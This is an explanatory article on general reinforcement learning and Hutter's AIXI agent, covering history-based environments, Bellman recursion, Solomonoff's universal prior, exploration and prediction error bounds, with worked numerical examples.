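# Universal Artificial Intelligence and General Reinforcement Learning

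## Acting when the whole past may matter

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns some data and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most textbook results assume that the agent sees everything relevant to its next decision, faces a finite number of situations, and can get back to any of them after a mistake. These assumptions make the environment easy to learn. General reinforcement learning drops them and deals with unknown environments whose next response may depend on everything that has happened since the first step.

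Marcus Hutter began developing a theory of such agents, called universal artificial intelligence, around 2000. Its best-known agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. AIXI is defined with a small set of terms that have hardly changed since. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) define them in almost the same way, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) gives the textbook treatment.

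### Histories, policies and environments

The agent and the environment take turns. In step t the agent chooses an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and outgoing network packets, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

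A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of the next action a after each history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of the next percept e after each history and action. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate. Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions and percepts, each conditioned on everything before it. Because both functions depend on the whole history, an action or percept can depend on something that happened ten thousand steps earlier.

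To simplify the mathematics, Leike assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and bounded rewards. Bounding the rewards loses little generality, because multiplying them all by a positive factor or adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best. A more problematic assumption is that the agent is outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. This is reasonable for a chess program but not for a robot whose computer is an object in the same room, a problem Leike acknowledges but sets aside.

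### What a future is worth

An agent that runs forever can collect infinite reward in many different ways, so plain sums cannot rank policies. The usual remedy is to discount: give each step a weight, and choose the weights so that their total is finite. The commonest choice is geometric, with each step weighing γ times as much as the one before, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h is then its expected discounted future reward:

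V^π_ν(h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

The expectation is over the futures that π and ν generate together. The factor 1 − γ scales the value to between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.7 is as good as a reward of 0.7 at every step. With other discount functions, one divides by the total remaining discount weight instead. The optimal value V∗_ν(h) is the highest value any policy can achieve from history h, and a policy is optimal in ν if it achieves that value after every history.

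An agent's effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small share ε of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, it is the smallest H for which γ^H is at most ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps with γ = 0.99 and 44 with γ = 0.9, whatever the agent's age. If step t instead has weight 1/t², the horizon for the same ε grows with age to roughly 99t steps, which is about 990 at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, its horizon shrinks as the end approaches. Because no reward exceeds 1, a planner that ignores everything beyond the effective horizon misjudges a policy's value by at most ε.

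Value also obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which here runs over histories:

V^π_ν(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · Q^π_ν(h, a)

Q^π_ν(h, a) = Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V^π_ν(hae) ]

Q is the value of taking action a now and following π afterwards, r is the reward in the percept e, and hae is the history one step later. The first line averages over the agent's choice of action. The second averages over the environment's response and splits the value into the immediate reward and the value of the new history. For the optimal value, the first line takes the maximum over actions instead of the average.

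This equation has the same form as the textbook one, with histories in place of states. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that the textbook equation has the same finite set of states on both sides, which gives a closed system that one can solve for the unknown values. With histories, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left, so the system never closes. The recursion still holds and is useful in proofs.

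### From slot machines to arbitrary worlds

Environments differ in how much of the history the next percept depends on. An environment is Markov if the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action.

| Class | The next percept depends on | What an agent that knows the environment must remember | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | the current action | nothing | a row of slot machines with fixed odds |
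| Markov decision process (MDP) | the latest observation and the current action | the latest observation | chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy |
| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | a hidden state that changes in a Markov way | how probable each hidden state is, given the history | a shopping trip without a list |
| General environment | the whole history | possibly all of it | a world that contains another learner |

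Each class contains the one above it. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, and an MDP is a POMDP whose state is fully observed. A POMDP with infinitely many hidden states can represent any environment, because the hidden state can be the whole history. General environments differ from the POMDPs that most researchers study in that there is no finite limit on what the hidden state has to store.

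The boundary between the classes also depends on what counts as an observation. A single frame of an Atari video game does not show which way a ball is moving. Leike notes that most of these games become Markov once the agent receives the latest four frames as one observation. Hutter similarly describes classical physics as approximately Markov if one looks at two successive moments instead of one.

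Other learners are a harder case. A learning agent's behaviour depends on its whole past, so it is not Markov, and an agent that models its world as an MDP therefore rules out any world that contains agents like itself. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a more general reason to start from histories, because a framework that begins with a finite-state MDP excludes many interesting environments from the start, whereas one that begins with histories can still be simplified later. An environment in any of the four classes may also contain traps, which are situations where no later behaviour can recover the lost reward.

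### A light that goes dark

In step 1 of a small game, a light shows red or green, each with probability 1/2. In step 2 the light is off. In step 3 the agent presses a red or a green button and gets a reward of 1 if the button matches the colour shown in step 1, and 0 otherwise. No other step gives a reward, and the agent's earlier actions have no effect. If step 3 carries all the discount weight, the value of a policy is its probability of pressing the matching button.

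A policy that sees only the latest observation sees "dark" when it must choose, whichever colour came first. It therefore presses red with the same probability p in both cases, and on average it earns ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½. This average is the same for every p, so practice cannot improve it. A policy that uses the history presses the colour that came first and earns 1.

The Bellman equation shows why the memoryless policy loses half the reward. The best button is worth 1 after both "red, dark" and "green, dark", so the average over colours is 1. The memoryless policy has to use the same button for both colours, so it averages before it maximizes, and each button is worth ½ on average. The Markov condition also fails at "dark", because the chance of a reward given only "dark" and the red button is ½, but given the whole history it is either 0 or 1.

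Researchers have long used such tasks to test memory. In the T-maze, which Bram Bakker introduced to reinforcement learning in 2001, a cue at the start of a corridor indicates whether the agent should turn left or right at the far end. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) strings many such corridors together and shows a new cue at the start of each, so the agent must also discard the old one.

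*More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated an agent with different levels of memory in a maze where it could go and look at an object that showed which end was the right one. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and walked straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learned to observe the object more times, and at 70% it learned to go back and check. With no memory at all, it stopped looking and guessed, which is reasonable because an agent cannot use information it does not retain.

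Outside such clean cases, the benefit of memory is harder to measure. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, hid some of the sensor readings of simulated walking bodies. More often than not, an agent with a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) did better with only some of the readings than a memoryless agent did with all of them. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the type of network and other features of the training, which can matter more than the missing information. The light game avoids this problem because simple arithmetic gives both values.

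### Why the whole history makes a poor state

Any environment becomes Markov if the whole history is treated as the state, because the next percept then depends only on the latest state and action. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) says that this always works but is "not very useful", because an environment in that form is hard or impossible to learn.

Standard methods learn by revisiting states. Q-learning, the best known of them, keeps a table with an estimate for each pair of state and action, and corrects the estimate whenever the pair recurs. The usual guarantees require every pair to occur many times, or even infinitely often. When the state is the whole history, it never recurs, because every step makes the history longer. After a million steps, the agent has been in a million different states, once each, and has no estimate for the current one. It can't fill the table in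 advance either, because two actions and four percepts already give about 10¹⁸ histories of length 20. Hutter concludes that one cannot learn by estimating frequencies of visits.

Agents can learn T-mazes by repetition because the experimenter restarts the maze. Restarting makes the strong assumption that nothing from before still matters, so two runs with the same cue count as the same situation. Such restarts are rare outside the laboratory. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue against the MDP on this point in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, and remark that their readers can never return to the state they were in before reading the sentence. They add that switching to POMDPs would not answer the objection, because they object to the assumption of resets and return visits that usually accompanies either formalism. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*,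 apply the argument to systems in use. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes its users' tastes, so its past recommendations shape the users it serves later.

To learn anything, an agent must be able to relate histories that are not identical. One option is to map histories to a small set of states that recur. In the game Battleship, an example from Tao and colleagues, the result of the last shot does not give the agent enough information, but a grid of all hits and misses so far is as good as the full history. The other option, which universal artificial intelligence takes, is to consider hypotheses about the whole environment. Each hypothesis covers every possible history, so evidence from one history bears on all the others.

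### Planning when the environment is known

If the agent knows μ, it has nothing to learn and only has to plan. To calculate the optimal value for a horizon of m steps, one takes the maximum over the first action, then the probability-weighted average over the percepts that may follow, then the maximum over the second action, and so on to step m, where one reads off the discounted reward. In practice, one works backwards from the last step. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that maximizing and averaging must alternate in time order, because the agent picks each action after seeing the earlier percepts and before seeing the later ones. A planner that took all the maxima first would choose a fixed list of actions in advance, and would earn ½ in the light game.

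An optimal policy for a known environment always exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum. At least one optimal policy is deterministic.

The planning problem is solved only in principle. With two actions, four percepts and the 459-step horizon from above, the tree of possible futures has more than 10⁴¹⁴ branches. Planning remains hard even when the environment is a known POMDP. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that computing an optimal policy for one is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) reviews later results showing that approximating an optimal policy to within a constant error is also PSPACE-hard, and that finding the best memoryless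 policy is NP-hard, even though such a policy can earn less reward than one that uses memory.

The general theory ignores limits on computation, at least at first. Leike defends this choice by considering which problems would remain if computation were unlimited. Chess and Go would become trivial, since a machine could search the whole game tree, but an agent in an unknown environment would still have to find out what environment it is in while choosing its actions.

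### Learning when it is not

Results on POMDPs confirm that this remaining difficulty is real. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) cites a theorem that, in the worst case, an agent needs a number of samples exponential in the length of an episode to learn a near-optimal policy, even with infinite computing power. For example, a combination lock that takes thirty binary moves and gives no feedback until the last one has about a billion possible codes, and an agent can only find the right one by trying them. Such cases depend on observations that carry almost no information. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough for a large class of POMDPs whose observations reveal something about the hidden state.

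The Bayesian approach to the general problem begins with a model class, the set of candidate environments that the agent takes seriously. The agent needs one because, without any restriction on what the environment may be, every future is as compatible with the past as every other. Next comes a prior, a positive weight w(ν) for each candidate, with all the weights adding up to 1. The agent needs it because many candidates will fit the data equally well for a long time, and it has to act anyway. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

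w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions) / ξ(percepts | actions)

Here ν(percepts | actions) is the probability that ν gives to all the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h. Without the posterior, experience would have no effect on what the agent expects. The ξ in the denominator is the Bayesian mixture, the prior-weighted average of all the candidates:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

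The agent needs the mixture ξ because planning requires a single environment. ξ qualifies because, like μ, it gives a probability for the next percept after any history and action. As Hutter describes it, the Bayesian keeps Bellman's equation and replaces the true distribution with the mixture.

The light game shows how an agent that doesn't know the rule can learn about it even though no history occurs twice. Suppose the game repeats with a fresh colour each round, and the agent considers two candidate rules, each with prior weight ½. Under "match", pressing the button of the same colour is rewarded with probability 0.9 and pressing the other button with probability 0.1. Under "opposite", these probabilities are swapped. In the first round, every button therefore has an expected reward of ½. Suppose the light shows red, the agent presses red, and it receives the reward. The odds for "match"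 are now 9 to 1, so the agent expects a matching press to be rewarded with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. In the second round the light shows green. The agent has never been in this situation, but it presses green because the red round was evidence for "match". If it is rewarded again, the weight of "match" rises to 81/82, or about 0.988.

An agent that knew the rule would have earned 0.9 on average in the first round. The Bayesian agent earned ½ because, like the memoryless policy earlier, it had to choose one button for two cases that called for different ones. In general, the value of any policy in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the candidates, so the optimal value in the mixture is at most the same average of the candidates' own optimal values, because the agent must use one policy for all of them.

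Everything so far works whether or not the true environment is among the candidates. Realizability is the assumption that it is. The agent needs this assumption because Bayes' rule can only move weight between the candidates it was given. If the red button always gives a reward, whatever the light shows, then both candidates are wrong and the true rule began with weight 0. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by a likelihood, so no evidence can raise it above 0. This is called misspecification. Under realizability, the mixture assigns every history at least w(μ) times its true probability, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Many of the theory's guarantees start from that inequality.

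The strength of this assumption depends on the class. It is too strong to be safe when the class contains only two rules about a light, but Leike considers it rather weak for a class as large as that of all computable environments. Bowling and Elelimy make no assumption about the environment. They ask afterwards whether the agent would have done better, in the situations it actually met, with some systematic change to its policy. This standard applies in any environment, but they acknowledge that it cannot rank two agents, since each will have met different situations.

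## AIXI: planning with all computable environments

A Bayesian agent needs a model class and a prior, and the general framework leaves both to the designer. AIXI's model class contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, and its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964 for predicting sequences that the predictor cannot influence, such as the weather. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) combined it with decision theory to guide an agent whose actions change what happens next. Hutter had set out the idea in a longer, 62-page report earlier that year. He first wrote the agent's name as AIξ, and "AIXI" spells out the Greek letter xi.

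### Weighing programs by their length

A universal Turing machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine U print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost always have a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

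Solomonoff's prior comes from imagining that someone feeds U random bits, tossing a fair coin for each bit that U reads. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability M(x) is the chance that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ_{q : U(q) starts with x} 2^(−ℓ(q))

M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length(q)) over all programs q whose output starts with x. Each q ends with the last bit that U reads before it finishes printing x.

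Suppose the output so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 for ever, and the other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only ones. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 0.97. If the next bit is 1, the alternating program no longer fits, and the longer one determines all later predictions. Leike connects the greater weight on shorter programs with Ockham's razor, which favours simple explanations, and the use of every program that fits the output with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that agrees with the evidence.

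### From sequences to environments

An environment responds to actions, so its program has to read them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes its percepts on the other. The environment's program must write each percept after reading the current action and before reading the next one. This rules out environments where a percept depends on actions the agent has not taken yet.

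AIXI's model class consists of the lower semicomputable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value but come with no bound on their error. This class is slightly larger than the class of computable environments because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that keep producing percepts forever. Such an algorithm would have to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. But an algorithm can list all programs, including those that stop producing percepts, and this gives a list of all the lower semicomputable environments.

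The class contains every POMDP with finitely many states and computable probabilities. Leike adds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, so the physical world may well be in the class too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, describes this as a widely accepted but disputed conjecture. Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that explaining consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

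The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of the shortest program that picks it out of the list. AIXI's mixture gives each environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)):

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions)

The probability that xi gives to these percepts, when the agent takes these actions, is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all environments nu in the class give to them. The weight of nu is one half to the power of its complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

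The second way to write the mixture leaves out the environments and sums over programs directly, as Solomonoff did:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_{q : q(actions) = percepts} 2^(−ℓ(q))

This sums 2^(−length of q) over all programs q that respond to these actions with exactly these percepts. The sum includes random environments even though every such program is deterministic, because a program can carry its own random bits. For example, if each percept is a fair coin flip, a program can consist of a fixed c-bit instruction to copy out the bits that follow, and then the flips themselves. For any particular n flips, this program has c + n bits, so its weight is 2^(−c) · 2^(−n). The first factor is the prior weight of the coin-flipping environment, and the second is the probability that a fair coin gives those n results. Leike credits Ian Wood and colleagues with proving in 2011 that the two definitions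 are equivalent. On a given machine, the two sums may differ, but only by a bounded factor.

### The rule that picks the action

AIXI plans in ξ exactly as an agent that knew the true environment would plan in μ. Hutter's original version has a fixed lifetime of m steps and adds up rewards without discounting. In step t, it takes the action

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

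| Part of the formula | In words |
|---|---|
| argmax_{aₜ} | the action for which everything to the right is largest |
| Σ_{eₜ} | added up over every percept that might follow it |
| … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} | with the best action and every possible percept in each later step, up to the last step m |
| (rₜ + … + rₘ) | the total reward from now until the last step |
| q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ | program q responds to all these actions, past and future, with exactly these percepts |
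| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | one half to the power of q's length in bits |

Equivalently, AIXI runs every possible policy against each program q that reproduces the history so far, and multiplies the reward the policy collects by 2^(−ℓ(q)). It sums these weighted rewards over all the programs, takes the next action of the policy with the highest total, and repeats the process after the next percept.

The formula applies Bayes' rule implicitly. The sum includes only programs that would have produced every past percept, and these programs keep their relative weights. Dividing by their total weight would give proper posterior weights, but it would also divide every action's score by the same number, so the best action would stay the same.

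In the light game, an agent with only two candidate rules could never learn that the red button always gives a reward. AIXI can learn this because a short program describes the rule, so AIXI gives the rule positive weight from the start. It also gives positive weight to rules that change every hundredth round and rules that depend on the agent's first action.

With discounting, AIXI can be defined more briefly as the policy that, after each history h, takes an action a with the highest optimal value Q∗_ξ(h, a) in the mixture. The designer must also choose a universal machine, a discount function and a rule for breaking ties, and different choices can give different agents. Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice, and was unsure whether it would matter much if it were long enough, for example 2 to the power of 2¹⁶ steps.

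### Programs that stop responding

Some programs print a few percepts and then halt or run forever without printing more. No algorithm can remove them all, so they stay in the sum. Suppose 60% of the weight consistent with a history belongs to programs that continue with one percept, 30% to programs that continue with another, and 10% to programs that never print again. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to 0.9. A function where the probabilities of all continuations add up to at most the probability of the history before them is called a semimeasure. The prior weights 2^(−K(ν)) also add up to at most 1.

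The usual practice is to leave the gap in the probabilities. Hutter notes that rescaling them to add up to 1 would make them no longer lower semicomputable, so they could not even be approximated from below. In the Bellman equation, the missing probability contributes no immediate or later reward, so a 10% gap has the same effect on planning as a 10% chance of getting reward 0 forever, which is the worst possible future when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gap can also be read as ignorance about what comes next.

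Hutter's original formula penalizes the gap even more heavily. It multiplies the total reward by the weight of programs that last until step m, so a reward counts for nothing if the program stops before then. For example, an agent with two steps left might have a choice of two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment produces no more output, and the second gives 0.1 in both steps. The original formula assigns the buttons values of 0 and 0.2, while the Bellman equation assigns them 1 and 0.2. Leike proved that the original formula does not correctly maximize expected reward and replaced it with the recursive one, though he calls this a minor technical correction.

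### Exploration without an exploration rule

Many learning algorithms have a separate rule for exploration, most commonly choosing a random action some fixed share of the time. AIXI has no such rule. Its value calculation already includes both the information gained from an unfamiliar action and the reward given up, so AIXI tries the action when the information is worth more.

Consider an agent with two slot machines. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The second arm either always pays 1, which has prior probability w, or always pays 0. One pull of the second arm is enough to find out which. If it pays 1, the agent stays with it and gets a value of 1. If it pays 0, the agent loses one step and returns to the safe arm for good, which is worth γ · 0.5 under geometric discounting. The value of trying the second arm is therefore

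w · 1 + (1 − w) · γ · 0.5

and the value of never trying it is 0.5. Trying is better only if w > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. With w = 0.1, trying is worth 0.505 and the agent pulls the second arm. With w = 0.08, trying is worth 0.494 and it pulls the safe arm.

The second agent will always pull the safe arm. That arm gives a reward of 0.5 in both cases, so pulling it provides no evidence about the other arm. After a million steps w is still 0.08, and the agent makes the same choice. If the other arm gives a reward of 1, the agent receives half the reward it could have, even though every prediction it makes about its own rewards is correct.

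A more patient agent explores more. The threshold is 1/3 for γ = 0.5 and about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Hutter remarked in 2000 that most problems of balancing exploration and exploitation vanish with a long enough horizon or a general enough prior. The example supports the claim about the horizon better than the claim about the prior, because for any fixed γ below 1, a prior can include the good arm but give it too little weight for the agent ever to try it.

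Genewein and colleagues distinguish AIXI's exploration from a bonus for novel observations. An agent with such a bonus may keep watching random static on a screen because it is always new. AIXI has no reason to watch the static unless it could help AIXI earn more reward, and AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough.

### What the choice of universal machine changes

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If one universal machine can simulate another with a 100-bit interpreter, any program for the second machine also runs on the first with 100 extra bits. If the reverse is also true, an environment's complexity differs by at most 100 bits between the two machines, but its prior weight can still differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

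For prediction, such a factor does only limited damage, because data keep arriving whatever the predictor believes, and enough data outweigh any fixed factor. Hutter wrote in both 2000 and 2003 that AIXI depends "slightly" on the machine. But an agent's beliefs affect which data it sees, and the two-armed example shows that even a small change of machine can change what the agent does. Suppose the only candidates are a bad second arm and a good one, and the program for the good one is k bits longer. The odds for the good arm are then 1 to 2^k, and the agent tries the arm if these odds are better than 1 − γ. For γ = 0.9, it tries the arm if k = 3, where w is about 0.11, and never tries it if k = 4, where w is about 0.06. So if k = 3, changing to a machine on which the good arm's program is one bit longer stops the agent from ever finding the better arm.

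Leike concludes that no theorem can limit the machine's effect on AIXI as one does for prediction, and he shows that a badly chosen machine can drastically affect AIXI's behaviour. One response is to look for a natural machine, without odd shortcuts for strange environments. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify such machines by how easily they imitate one another, but found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One can also require a short interpreter to and from some reference machine, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine.

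A more practical response is to supply data. Hutter suggested in 2000 that designers could present background knowledge in the agent's first few percepts instead of building it in. Genewein and colleagues, who suspect that the choice of machine matters in practice, similarly recommend training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would help the agent with the two arms, because w would rise above the threshold if the agent's first observation were a reliable record of the second arm paying someone else. But supplying data only works for facts that someone has already gathered.

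### What Hutter claimed

Hutter's main claim in 2000 was that "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal". He called an agent universal if it does not depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. A universal agent is universally optimal if no program can solve or learn in significantly fewer interaction steps, ignoring computing time. In 2003 he wrote that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". His 2005 book repeats the sentence about universal optimality.

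Hutter argued partly by analogy with prediction. An agent that plans with the true μ is optimal by definition. Solomonoff had shown that the predictions of his universal prior converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable, and Hutter had shown that a predictor using this prior makes few more errors than one using the true probabilities. He therefore expected that an agent would also lose little performance if ξ replaced μ.

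The last step is the weak point. Hutter noted in 2000 that convergence holds only for the history that actually occurs, whereas planning compares this history with others that would follow from different actions. The agent that stays with the safe arm can therefore predict its own history correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if it switched. In 2003 Hutter stated that no active agent can have bounds like those for prediction, and he turned to weaker standards of performance. He was therefore right to write "expect", because universal optimality was a conjecture supported by a good argument by analogy.

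Genewein and colleagues correctly make the narrower claim that AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Leike regards AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence because the average depends on the prior.

### What AIXI is for

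In 2003 Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. Driving a car, unlike chess, would stay hard even with unlimited computing power, and he thought this was because nobody had defined the problem properly. AIXI's definition covers both tasks. In his view, this reduces artificial intelligence to questions of computation, which remain very hard.

Leike (2016) treats AIXI as a description of a strong AI that leaves out the details of the AI's learning algorithm and its shortcuts for choosing actions. He rejects the idea that AIXI prescribes how to build one, and points out that neural networks easily outperformed the existing approximations of AIXI.

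Genewein and colleagues place AI systems on a continuum from artificial general intelligence (AGI) through superintelligence to AIXI. AGI is roughly as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. Researchers can study superintelligence by extrapolating from current systems, but a superintelligence may be very different from the extrapolation. AIXI provides an upper limit, which real systems can only approach because AIXI is incomputable.

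They caution that a fair comparison between AIXI and a language model must first give AIXI the same training data, because AIXI is a learning algorithm and a trained model has already seen a large part of the internet. Even then, a specialized system may do better on a particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to outperform it only eventually, as the set of tasks becomes broader.

Genewein and colleagues are closer to Leike than they seem on whether AIXI offers a recipe for building AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide instructions for building a modern combustion engine, and they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But they find more practical guidance in it than Leike does. Training a large model to predict internet-scale data can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and AIXI's structure suggests adding explicit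 planning. They say the arguments that this could lead to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive.

The harder disagreement is about the scale itself. AIXI is at the top because the Legg–Hutter measure, which Genewein and colleagues use to define the continuum, scores agents by the same weighted average that AIXI maximizes. Anyone who doubts that measure has no reason to accept AIXI as the upper end. Genewein and colleagues themselves note that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to be useful in this one. Averaging over a smaller model class would bring back the strong assumptions that AIXI was meant to avoid. They mention a different universal machine as a milder remedy, but nobody has found a neutral way to choose one.

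## What realizability guarantees about prediction

Hutter's case for AIXI started from prediction, where a Bayesian mixture has strong guarantees. Nearly all of these guarantees follow from one inequality, which is useful only if the true environment has positive prior weight.

### One inequality

The mixture ξ is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions), one for each candidate, and no term is negative. Dropping every term except the one for the true environment μ can only make the sum smaller:

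ξ(percepts | actions) ≥ w(μ) · μ(percepts | actions)

This property is called dominance. It holds with the same constant w(μ) for every sequence of actions and percepts, however long. If the true environment has prior weight 1/1,000, ξ gives every history at least a thousandth of its true probability.

That tightly limits persistent error. The ratio of ξ's probability to μ's starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by the ratio for that step's percept. Ten steps in which ξ gave the actual percept half its true probability would bring the ratio down to 1/1,024, which is too low. Such steps must be rare, unless other steps in which ξ gives the actual percept more than its true probability offset them.

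### A limit on the total error

On average, ξ cannot make up for bad steps in this way. To see why, take the error of a single prediction to be its relative entropy:

Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · ln( μ(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a) )

The error at each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one, averaged over percepts drawn from μ. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so errors at different steps can't cancel. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If a reward has a true probability of 0.9 and ξ predicts 0.5, the error is about 0.37 nats.

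The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its one-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The expected one-step errors over the first n steps therefore add up to the relative entropy of the whole sequence, which is the expected value of ln(μ/ξ) for all n percepts together. By dominance, μ/ξ never exceeds 1/w(μ), so

total expected error ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The right side does not depend on the number of steps, so the same bound holds for all time. It also holds for any policy, because the policy's action probabilities are the same under μ and ξ and cancel in the ratio.

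In AIXI's class, an environment with a complexity of 100 bits has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The total error over all time is then at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69 nats. Over the first million steps, the average error is at most 0.00007 nats per step.

Pinsker's inequality translates this into probabilities. If the probability ξ assigns to some event in the next step is off by more than 0.1, the error in that step is more than 0.02 nats. The expected number of such steps is therefore below 3,500, however long the agent runs.

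Realizability also limits the number of wrong guesses in a deterministic environment. Suppose the 100-bit environment is deterministic and a predictor always guesses the percept to which ξ assigns the highest probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, ξ gave the actual percept a probability of at most ½, so the probability ξ assigns to the whole sequence falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

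In a random environment, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes, so the predictor using ξ should be judged against it. Leike derives a bound from Hutter's work which implies that if the predictor that knows μ makes a million mistakes on average, the one using ξ makes at most about 24,000 more. The worst case requires probabilities very close to even. If there are only two possible percepts and their true probabilities always differ from ½ by at least 0.1, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most 693.

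These limits do not determine when the errors happen. A short program can describe an environment that follows one rule for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then switches to another, and no amount of earlier data lets ξ predict the switch. Leike notes that even on a fully predictable sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's prior assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable rate.

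### Merging of beliefs

A planner must predict more than the next percept, because the value of a policy depends on the whole future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a predictor's beliefs merge with the truth under absolute continuity, which requires that any event to which the predictor gives probability 0 also has a true probability of 0. Merging means that, with true probability 1, the total variation distance between the predictor's forecast and the true one goes to 0 as the history grows. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two forecasts give to any event, including events about the infinite future.

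Dominance implies the condition. If ξ gives an event probability 0, then w(μ) times its true probability is also 0, and w(μ) is positive.

Leike illustrates merging with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. No finite number of black ravens proves it, because the next one could be white. But if the true environment produces only black ravens and is in the model class, the probability ξ assigns to the hypothesis converges to 1.

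The theorem holds even if the environment keeps changing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) applies it to a policy and an environment together and points out that the environment may contain other agents that are still learning. But the environment must still have positive weight, and one that contains another AIXI has zero weight because it is outside AIXI's class.

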